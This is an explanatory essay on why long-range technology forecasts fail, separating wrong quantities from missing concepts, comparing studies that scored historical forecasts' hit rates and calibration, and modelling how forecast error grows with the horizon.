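# Wrong quantities and missing concepts in long-range technology forecasting

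## Two ways a long-range forecast goes wrong

Long-range technology forecasting predicts, ten or more years ahead, what people will be able to make and roughly when. Governments have produced such forecasts since at least 1937, when a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn published a study of new inventions with President Roosevelt's blessing. Time's *Whither Technology?* gives the study's length as 450,000 words. Many old forecasts look poor in hindsight, but for different reasons, as two cases from computing show.

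In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The blog Conversable Economist reprints their wording in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). By 1968, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the strongest programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, forty years after the prediction. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failed prediction to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is.

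The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made a different kind of mistake. In a 1999 foreword to *Profiles of the Future*, his 1962 book on the limits of technology, he says that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object that held a whole library (reproduced in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*). If someone had added that he could find any word in it instantly and display it in scores of typefaces at any size, he would have protested that no imaginable technology could do that. He had thought of the storage, but he could not have forecast full-text search or word processing.

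Simon and Newell made a *quantity error*, which is a wrong number, date or growth rate for something the forecaster had named. Clarke's forecast had a *missing concept*, an idea that is absent from a forecast but later proves decisive for its subject. A working test for telling them apart is whether the forecaster could have written down the question he got wrong. Simon and Newell could have asked in what year a computer would be chess champion, and in effect they did. Clarke in 1962 could not have asked in what year most typists would switch to word processors.

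A forecaster who gets a quantity wrong can still defend the forecast. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a citation for his chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That claim is a stretch for anyone who had planned around 1967, but fair enough for a reader who only wanted to know whether to take computer chess seriously. A forecaster who was missing a concept has no such defence, because he wrote nothing that could come true given more time.

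### Clarke's failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke's classification of bad forecasts is still the best known. In two chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, both titled "Hazards of Prophecy", he divides the famous blunders into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, he uses the available facts correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and he does not allow that they might exist. Clarke thought the second kind less blameworthy and more interesting.

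His leading example of failed nerve is Simon Newcomb, the American astronomer who argued that nobody would build a practical flying machine. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article of September 1901, Newcomb based much of his case on scaling. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight, because weight follows the cube of length, but multiplies its wing surface by only four, because surface follows the square. Each enlargement therefore leaves less lift per pound. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require a metal of which a sheet twenty metres square and one millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. A steel sheet of that size would weigh about three tons. He published a later version of the argument on 22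 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew on 17 December, according to the dates in Today in Science History.

Clarke says that the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, in the writings of Cayley, Stringfellow and Chanute, and that Newcomb lacked the courage to face them. Newcomb's fuller essay, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, suggests a less simple explanation. It correctly explains that a wing held at any given slant will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, but his scaling argument leaves out speed. Lift rises with the square of airspeed as well as with wing area, so a machine doubled in every dimension can carry its eightfold weight by flying about 41 per cent faster. This requires much more horsepower per pound, which engineers can work on. Newcomb also asks whether a machine of steel, cloth and wire could fly by "electricity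 or steam", whereas the Wrights used a gasoline engine.

A forecaster can also go wrong by expecting a missing concept where none is needed, as Newcomb did with flight. He wrote in 1901 that the wisest man of a century earlier, asked to imagine the coming age, would have included the flying machine but left out the steamship, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. He inferred that long-sought wonders come only through some means that earlier workers had not conceived of, and that flight must wait for one, perhaps control over gravity. He thought flight needed a new law of nature, when it needed better engines and wings.

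Clarke's first example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers might determine the forms, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never know their chemical make-up. The spectroscope, which spreads light into its colours so that an observer can identify the chemical elements in its source, proved him wrong. Within fifty years of Comte's death, most of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke thinks nobody could have imagined the instrument, so he does not blame Comte.

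The other well-known case is Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to work out the structure of the atom and who made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. He died in 1937, five years before physicists in Chicago started the first chain reaction. Rutherford had not allowed for a nuclear reaction that gives out more energy than it takes to start, as the fission of uranium does. Clarke, in the chapter as reprinted in *Arthur C. Clarke*, adds that until 1940 the scientists who did expect to release atomic energy almost certainly pictured elaborate electrical machines, and would have thought it a joke to do it by bringing two lumps of metal together. Ogburn's committee was in no better position to foresee atomic energy, which was not among the thirteen inventions it urged planners to study at once in 1937. Those inventions included television, synthetic rubber and the mechanical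 cotton picker.

### Why Clarke's division is not the same one

Clarke's failure of imagination is nearly the same as a missing concept, but his failure of nerve is not the same as a quantity error, as one of his own examples shows. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel and so would carry a negligible payload. He let his listeners conclude that it was impracticable. His figure was correct, but he also knew about the atomic bomb, which made even a small payload worth delivering. Anyone who knew that the bomb weighed five tons could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, against fourteen for the German V-2. The Americans largely dropped the idea for half a decade, while the Russians built the rocket. Cherwell had the right number and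 the necessary concepts, but he misjudged whether anyone would want the rocket enough to pay for it.

Clarke was also classifying claims of impossibility according to how much scientists knew at the time. His scheme doesn't cover forecasters who promised too much too soon, as Simon and Newell did. He writes that "My only concern is with what, not with when", which excludes most quantity errors.

His examples show that the working test needs refining. It has to apply to the step in the reasoning that failed, rather than to the question the forecaster answered. Comte could have written down the question "what are the stars made of?", and he answered it wrongly. If that were enough to make his mistake a quantity error, with "never" as the wrong date, the same would be true of Rutherford and everyone else who calls a thing impossible, because they have to name the thing to rule it out. Comte's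 reasoning failed when he assumed that an observer could learn from a star's light only where the star is and how it moves. He could not have written down the question of what the colours in that light reveal about the elements in the star.

### The distinction in a formula

Forecasts often come as formulas, and there the two errors take a more exact shape. Someone who expects a quantity to grow at a steady yearly rate writes

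y(T) = y(0) × (1 + g)^T

where y(0) is today's value, g is the growth rate and T is the *forecast horizon*, the time between making the forecast and the date it speaks of. Isaac Asimov's forecasts of 1964 for the year 2014, to which Scientific American returned when they fell due, had a forecast horizon of fifty years. A *parameter error* is a wrong value for y(0) or g. It grows with the horizon: a forecaster who sets g at 40 per cent when the truth is 30 is about twice too high after ten years and about nine times too high after thirty.

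A *structural error* is a fault in the formula itself. The formula either omits a variable on which the outcome depends or has the wrong form, such as steady growth for something that levels off. When a forecast is written as a formula, quantity errors become parameter errors, and missing concepts usually become structural errors. Measuring g more carefully does not correct a structural error.

A 1926 calculation by Professor A. W. Bickerton goes wrong in both ways. Bickerton tried to show that no one could shoot a projectile at the Moon, and Arsov reproduces the passage with Clarke's analysis of it. Bickerton reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second to escape the Earth, which takes 15,180 calories of energy per gram. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", holds fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that the explosive has a tenth of the energy needed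 to lift even itself, and that the proposal is "basically impossible".

Clarke's first objection concerns the value. Violence is beside the point in a rocket fuel, and kerosene with liquid oxygen holds much more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does. But suppose the better fuel held twice as much. Bickerton's sum would still come out five times short, and his conclusion would stand. The second objection is the one that destroys it: the fuel does not have to escape from the Earth. The rocket can burn it close to the ground, provided the energy goes into the payload. Bickerton had required

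energy per gram of fuel ≥ energy to lift one gram clear of the Earth

when the condition is closer to

(grams of fuel per gram of payload) × energy per gram of fuel ≥ energy to lift one gram clear of the Earth.

The missing variable is the ratio of fuel to payload. Including it changes the conclusion from "impossible" to "at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine per pound of payload".

A ratio of ten is itself far too low. Clarke notes that the dead weight of tanks and motor pushes it up. The exhaust also carries energy away. The standard rocket equation accounts for this and gives a ratio of about 23, even for a perfectly efficient engine burning Bickerton's explosive. The Soviet probe that reached the Moon in 1959 used several hundred tons of propellant to deliver half a ton. Clarke's case still holds, because with the right variables, even a number wrong by a factor of ten or more gave the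 right answer to Bickerton's question.

Bickerton had less excuse than Comte, because the principles of space travel were in print, in the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard, before he wrote. He missed an *overlooked concept*, one that someone had already published when the forecast was made. An *unformed concept* is one that nobody had yet stated. Clarke's clearest example is X-rays. Before Röntgen discovered them in 1895, he says, not even the most daring prophet had suggested that doctors might see inside a living body, so a forecast of surgery written in 1890 could not have included them. More reading would have prevented Bickerton's error, but the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre held that nothing could have helped the forecaster of 1890, since anyone who can predict such an idea in detail already has it.

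### Mixed cases

Most real failures are a mixture of the two. In the most common mixture, the forecaster predicts the right thing but gets the date wrong. In a novel he wrote in 1947, Clarke put the first lunar impact in 1959, which was exactly right, and the first landing by people in 1978, which was nine years late. In a talk in about 1970 he made the opposite error, promising a home console with screen, camera, keyboard and microphone "within ten years". Most households waited closer to thirty. These are quantity errors, and they are fairly forgivable when the forecaster has admitted to being unsure.

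*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations as "very likely" before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half arrived in time, which is poor calibration on any ordinary reading of "very likely". Calibration and the *hit rate*, the share of stated predictions that came true on time, cover only events that the forecaster listed. Detecting missing concepts requires *coverage*, the share of decisive developments that the forecaster named at all.

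The two kinds of error are harder to separate when a forecaster knows about a technology but misses its importance. In the same talk, Clarke told of the chief engineer of the British Post Office who, asked about the telephone, answered that the Americans needed it but the British had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, but it doesn't fit his own 1962 definition, because the vital fact, a working telephone, was already there. The engineer didn't foresee what people would do with the device, so any estimate he made of the number of telephones in Britain would have been far too low. That would have been an error of quantity caused by a missing concept of how the telephone would be used.

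In Clarke's companion story, critics expected the early motor car to be of limited use because there were no roads outside the cities. They were right about the roads but treated their absence as fixed, when the car itself was going to change it. In a formula, that would count as a structural error, even though every concept in it was familiar.

Last, a missing concept may leave no trace except a wrong growth rate. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed automatic calculating machines to be built from cogs and gears. A forecaster in 1871, the year Babbage died, might have named automatic calculation as a coming technology and projected its speed from the steady improvement of machine tools. Clarke puts the gain from electronics, which arrived in the 1940s, at thousands and millions of times over anything mechanical. The forecaster's list of technologies would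 have looked complete, and his only visible error would have been a rate of improvement set too low. He could not have corrected that rate without the idea of an electronic machine.

The Hudson Institute, the research organisation that Kahn founded, expected super helicopters and giant supersonic jets. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, points out that people crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and by six-hour flight in 1969, and that the service was essentially the same thirty years later. The forecast growth rate was again wrong, this time too high, because the trend had stopped and not because an unforeseen vehicle had replaced the jet. The two errors would look alike on a chart of speed against time, so telling them apart requires knowing the history behind each line.

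## How to score an old technology forecast

The usual way to judge an old forecast is to count how many of its statements came true. The count sounds objective, but it depends heavily on choices that the scorer makes before counting anything. A careful scorer works in this order:

1. Choose the forecasts before knowing how they fared.
2. Fix what each one claims, by what date, and what would count as its coming true.
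3. Find out what happened.
4. Have several judges rate each forecast independently.
5. Compare the hit rate with the confidence that the forecaster stated.
6. Compare it with what a naive method would have scored on the same statements.

Long-range forecasts rarely allow all six steps. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had completed them and concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. He gives seven reasons, each of which interferes with a particular step: vague wording, outcomes that are hard to check, unstated confidence, no baseline, weak incentives for accuracy, no way to identify what made a forecast accurate, and doubtful relevance to the forecasts people make today.

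### Choosing the forecasts

Optimists and pessimists about long-range forecasting each cite a few old predictions that support their view. Scoring a whole body of forecasts that someone chose for another purpose avoids this bias. Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations suit this well because they form a closed list on five pages of *The Year 2000*, and Albright scored every one.

Other scorers had to assemble a sample. Open Philanthropy commissioned Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) and chose 17 documents for it based on their analytical rigour and relevance. One document only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, covering technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources.

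For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. He half-remembered that science fiction has a "Big Three" and looked them up, which gave him Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research firm Arb then searched about a third of their nonfiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions. This took about eight weeks, which is one reason such studies are scarce. *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (Spicer, 2025) describes an attempt to automate parts of the work.

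Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works of the 1990s that described warfare in 2020. They kept five, including a 1991 adventure novel, and they remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of some of its technology. Scoring a novel they already admired for its accuracy may bias the sample toward successful forecasts.

The score also describes only the people whose forecasts were chosen, and two of Muehlhauser's seven obstacles suggest it may not apply to forecasters today. Few long-range forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to strive for accuracy. And a modern forecaster who has trained with probabilities may do better, or may be attempting something harder. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the seven obstacles by asking experts precise questions with fixed answers, at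 horizons of up to 25 years. But when he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

### Fixing what each forecast claims

Some old forecasts are specific, such as one from 1972 that put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are vague. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this might be true of different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

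Some forecasts make no sense when read literally. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's 1964 report for the RAND Corporation predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight, rocket-type weapon, but soldiers had carried one, the bazooka, since 1942. Mullins and her colleagues assumed they must be misreading such items, and recorded that these needed more interpretation than most. They also wrote a standard lexicon so that different researchers would interpret vague phrases the same way.

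Scorers have to decide how far from its predicted date an event can fall before the forecast counts as wrong. The innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted only had to arrive before the century ended. Mullins instead allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. Under this rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passes if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Simon and Newell's chess prediction, made in 1957 for 1967, would have passed if a computer had become champion between 1964 and 1970. The window widens with the horizon, so a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years in either direction and still pass.

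Most of the predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. They can then be scored, but against a date the scorer supplied.

Scorers must also decide what counts as arrival. Kott and Perconti counted a military technology as having arrived if some developed country had built a working system and either qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or used it experimentally. They did not ask whether armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as well as on engineering. Their standard is reasonable for planning research, but lenient. Clarke's home console of about 1970 would pass as soon as one manufacturer put one on sale, years before most households had anything similar.

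Kott and Perconti also dropped statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and removed the caveats from the rest. For example, they shortened "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" to "X will be available". Removing the caveats is unfair to cautious forecasters when X fails to appear and gives them too much credit when it does.

### Finding the outcome and rating it

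A precise forecast can still be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, or used Gross National Product, a measure that had gone out of use. The team considered 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could check only 435 of them, or 57 per cent, so it is unknown whether the rest were more or less accurate.

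Ratings need several judges because reasonable people disagree about whether a thing has happened. Albright recruited eight, from a range of sciences and from both industry and universities. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, sets out the scale they used:

- 1, "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
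- 3, "Not Yet": it might still happen
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an innovation as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to multiple uses for lasers and the pervasive business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives.

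Muehlhauser notes that averaging is technically improper here, because the steps on the scale are ranks rather than measured distances. He doubts that this changes the overall picture, but it could easily change the result for a single forecast. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it has not happened. If five say "Okay" and three say "Not Yet", the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thinks it has happened. Because the scale combines whether the technology arrived with how impressive the prediction was, a few enthusiastic judges can outweigh a majority.

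Kott and Perconti engaged ten senior Army scientists, each of whom rated only the statements within their expertise. Each of the 81 statements received at least four ratings, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. When raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing opinion rather than the average, giving extra weight to the raters who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

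The average score was 0.76. If a statement passes when it is at least half true, 66 of the 81 pass, or 81 per cent. If it must be more than half true, 59 pass, or 73 per cent. The assessment also reports that 89 per cent of the statements named a direction of research that had advanced and still attracted investment. This figure is much less impressive, since a technology can attract investment for decades without working. However, the assessment was published in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due, so a few of the failures still had time to come true.

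The fourth study in the table below is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote. It applied the same 30 per cent window to technology forecasts with mostly shorter horizons.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
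| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, in six domains | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Working system, with part credit | 76% |

The highest figure in the table is more than five times the lowest, but this is weak evidence of who forecast best, because the studies used different criteria. Even the two studies that used the same rule differ on how success changes as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that success fell sharply beyond ten years, while Mullins found about the same rate at ten years (34 per cent), at 11 to 20 (33 per cent) and beyond 20 (36 per cent). *The Year 2000* scores about 45 per cent on Albright's list and 12 out of 32 on the forecasts that Mullins verified from it.

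### Why computing forecasts score better

Despite the differences in method, forecasts about computers and communications were the most accurate. Albright sorted the hundred innovations into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, materials, health and the environment. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communications were accurate, while no other field did better than about half.

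Kott and Perconti found something similar a generation later. Forecasts about sensing, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at targets in plain sight scored lowest, at 0.50. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if half-true statements count as hits, and about once in 30 times if they don't. Fye and colleagues also report that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the others.

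Albright explains these successes by pointing to trends that were already visible. By 1967 computing hardware had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, and it continued to. Cheaper parts let more people experiment, and their improvements made the parts cheaper still. A forecaster who extended the trend would be roughly right about what people could build. If Albright is right, these forecasts succeeded because the forecasters had the right growth rate for something they had already named.

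The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. Fye and colleagues say that their data do not explain the pattern, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". Computing forecasts may also pass more often because their wording is easier to satisfy. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, requires less than months of human hibernation. Separating the two explanations would require forecasts of equal difficulty in different fields, and Kahn and Wiener did not write their list for that comparison. Muehlhauser lists this lack of any design that would identify causes as his sixth obstacle.

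Comparisons of forecasting methods have the same problem. In Mullins's sample, 48 per cent of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16 per cent of those from expert opinion. Among events that did happen, the trend forecasts missed the date by about five years on average and the expert forecasts by ten. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report, so the gap may reflect the particular experts consulted or the year they were asked, rather than expert opinion in general.

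The longer-range forecasts that Mullins studied do not support Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. That conclusion would imply asking experts for concepts and using trend lines for dates. In Mullins's trimmed sample, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts described an event that she could date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends.

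### Comparing the score with the stated confidence

A hit rate of 45 per cent is very good for a forecaster who claimed 45 per cent certainty but bad for one who claimed 90. Most old forecasts use only words like "likely" or "possibly", or give no level of confidence, so their hit rates can't be compared with the certainty claimed. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to giving a number. They wrote that responsible opinion could be found in favour of "a great likelihood" of each innovation arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

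Muehlhauser compares two readings of this sentence. The forecasters may have expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. Or they may have agreed that 90 to 95 of them were each quite likely to arrive, with "a great likelihood" meaning something like 65 to 90 per cent.

He prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 in favour, so the highest probability is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the 25 go that high and are less likely than the hundred, each of the hundred must be above 83 per cent.

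About 45 of the innovations arrived, so Muehlhauser calls Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review in which untrained people who claimed 90 per cent confidence on general knowledge questions were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Even if the list's "very likely" meant only 65 per cent, about 58 of the ninety innovations should have arrived. Kahn and Wiener's best defence is that the book disclaims any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, but that is a weak defence for a list headed "very likely".

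Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks this matters less, because they may still have made interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. The distinction is fair, and a reader can discount an author's certainty. But someone deciding in 1967 how much to spend on preparing for item 35 would have needed to know how much to discount the book's certainty, and nothing in the book indicated that the answer was about half.

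### Comparing it with a naive baseline

A forecaster can reach any hit rate by choosing easy statements. Muehlhauser's example is the prediction that the world will hold more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test needs a second score on the same statements from a method that takes no skill, such as a poll of educated people taken when the forecaster wrote or a straight extension of the existing trend. Nobody took such a poll about Kahn and Wiener's list in 1967, and it is too late to take one now.

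When a forecast's questions have a fixed set of possible answers, random guessing is a suitable baseline. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care that predicted nine developments would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved right. Tossing a coin would have got nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty, so the result is some evidence of skill, but not much.

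A hit rate can overstate forecasting skill when the list includes opposing forecasts, because one of them is almost certain to count as a hit whatever happens. Kott and Perconti's list, for example, includes both O'Hanlon's forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms and a forecast that a laser on a combat aircraft would be able to destroy another aircraft. It also includes a similar pair about electromagnetic guns.

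Mullins tried to construct a random baseline for open-ended forecasts. She imagined a guesser who picks a horizon anywhere between 1 and 36 years for an event that may fall anywhere in a 59-year span. The window for success is 60 per cent of the horizon, so it averages about 11 years, or about 19 per cent of the span. Her more detailed calculation gives 21 per cent. Quantitative trend forecasts did clearly better, succeeding 49 per cent of the time in the trimmed sample.

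Expert opinion scored 17 per cent, with ten successes out of 58, which was below the guesser. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess. She tested whether a method's score was so low that it must be worse than guessing. The experts' score was not that low, since a guesser might easily have achieved the same result, but this does not show that the experts were better than guessing.

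Muehlhauser does not find the baseline convincing. The 21 per cent depends on the assumed span of years. Lengthening the span from 59 years to 100 lowers the rough figure from 19 per cent to 11, even though the forecasts are unchanged. The baseline also assumes a guesser who knows nothing, while a real competitor in 1967 could have used information from the news.

### Whether futurists have done "fine"

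Arb tried to make up for the missing baseline by rating how difficult each prediction had been. A 1 meant that the predicted development was already generally known, a 3 meant that it was speculative but on trend, and a 5 meant that no trend pointed to it. These ratings are also a matter of opinion. For example, Arb moved one of Clarke's successful predictions, about communications satellites, from the difficult group down to a 3, but Karnofsky thinks it should have stayed in the difficult group.

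Arb sorted the predictions into right, wrong and unclear. Karnofsky reports hit rates that leave out the unclear ones, while the last column below counts them as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate, unclear left out | Hit rate, unclear as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

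Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine". He finds Asimov impressive because about half of Asimov's predictions came true and many were far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on a telephone screen and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Of the 17 difficult Heinlein predictions that Arb could settle, one came true. Gavin Leech, writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), similarly concludes that the three weren't great but weren't terrible.

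A forecaster's score depends a lot on how generously the scorer reads the predictions. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four were unclear. He scores 83 per cent if the unclear ones are excluded and 50 per cent if they count against him. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Sputnik flew eight years later, but the scorers marked him wrong, apparently because they took him to mean travel for the masses. Yet they marked him right for predicting that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, which matches autopilots only on a generous reading.

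The record looks close to hopeless if a sceptic starts from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of the Big Three. On a strict count, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for predicting ever faster technological growth, scores 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Several others on the list wrote too vaguely to score.

Kurzweil's predictions show how widely two scores for the same list can differ. His admirers credit him with 86 per cent of 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct". A check of the list they cite gave 7 per cent. Karnofsky reports two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Counting the weakly true and weakly false, his predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. These assessments don't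 all cover the same predictions, so scoring rules don't explain the whole range of results. But the 86 and 7 per cent figures cover a single list, so the gap between them must come from how it was scored.

The two sides also want the score for different purposes. Karnofsky wants to know whether forecasts of advanced AI are worth considering, so he asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about events decades away. For that purpose, a hit rate of one in three on difficult questions is encouraging, and he deliberately had nobody score confidence. The sceptic wants to know whose methods to trust next time, so he marks Kurzweil down heavily for continuing to extend exponential curves after earlier predictions from the same reasoning had failed. Both can be right, since a reader may consider futurists' forecasts without adopting their methods. But neither side has a real baseline,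 so calling the record "fine" still depends on a judgement about how hard the predictions were.

### What a hit rate leaves out

All of these scores are hit rates, so a development that the forecaster never mentioned cannot count as a miss. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than any problem with the ratings, and one common to the whole literature. They write that failing to forecast a technology is just as serious as wrongly forecasting one, because a country that overlooks a critical weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands, but they did not try to count such failures.

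Coverage, the share of decisive developments that the forecaster named, must therefore be measured separately from the hit rate. In an invented example, a forecaster makes 20 predictions about an industry and 16 come true on time, so his hit rate is 80 per cent, better than most of the real forecasters above. Historians later agree that ten developments decided the industry's course. He had named five of them, so his coverage is 50 per cent. If the historians had found 15 decisive developments and he had named the same five, his coverage would have been 33 per cent and his hit rate still 80 per cent.

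Different errors lower the two scores. Suppose one of the five developments he named arrived a decade late. That is a quantity error, already counted among his four misses, but it does not reduce his coverage because he had the idea. The five developments he never named are missing concepts. They halve his coverage but do not affect his hit rate, unless one of them also made a number he wrote down wrong, as electronics would have done to an 1871 forecast of how fast machines could calculate.

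A forecaster who expects to be scored only on his hit rate has a reason to keep his list short and safe. Suppose he got 16 of 20 predictions right, and had also made ten speculative ones, two of which came true and proved decisive. His hit rate would fall from 80 per cent to 60, but his coverage, the share of decisive developments he predicted, would rise from 50 per cent to 70. Most people preparing for the industry's future would rather have had the longer list, but it would have scored lower in every study in this section.

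## How to measure error in a forecast quantity

A hit rate counts every miss the same. In 2000, 109 million Americans had mobile phones. A 1980 forecast of 50 million and one of 900,000 would both count as misses, though the first is about half the actual number and the second is less than a hundredth of it. For anything that grows or shrinks by percentages, the natural measure of error is the ratio of forecast to outcome, or the logarithm of that ratio, whose size is the same whether the forecast is double the outcome or half of it.

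### Extending a straight line

The simplest way to forecast such a quantity is to plot its past values on a logarithmic scale and extend the line. Equal distances on this scale stand for equal ratios, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. Taking logarithms of the growth formula y(T) = y(0) × (1 + g)^T shows why:

log y(T) = log y(0) + T × log(1 + g)

The slope of the line is log(1 + g). The forecaster needs no theory of why the quantity grows. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) calls this a major weakness because it discourages people from looking for the forces behind a trend.

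A real record wobbles around its line, and the likely error of a forecast depends on what happens after each wobble. If costs always return to the line, wobbles do little harm however far ahead one looks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume that costs do not return. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

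The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The noise n is a random shock, different each year, with standard deviation K. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises it in every later year. Farmer and Lafond report that this version forecasts better on average than the one in which costs return to the line, especially over short horizons.

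### How the error grows with the horizon

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then projects it t years ahead. New shocks arrive in each of those t years and add up. If they are independent, their variances add too, giving K²t. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecaster applies the same wrong drift t times over, it contributes K²t²/m. The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

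K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose K is 0.2, so that a typical year departs from the trend by about 20 per cent. The forecaster has 20 years of changes and forecasts 30 years ahead. New shocks add 0.04 × 30, or 1.2, to the variance, and error in the estimated drift adds 0.04 × 900/20, or 1.8. The standard error is the square root of the total, 3.0, which is about 1.7 in natural logarithms, or a factor of between five and six either way. If the central forecast is a price of $1, the actual price has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 18 cents and $5.65. The 95 per cent range runs from about 3 cents to $32.

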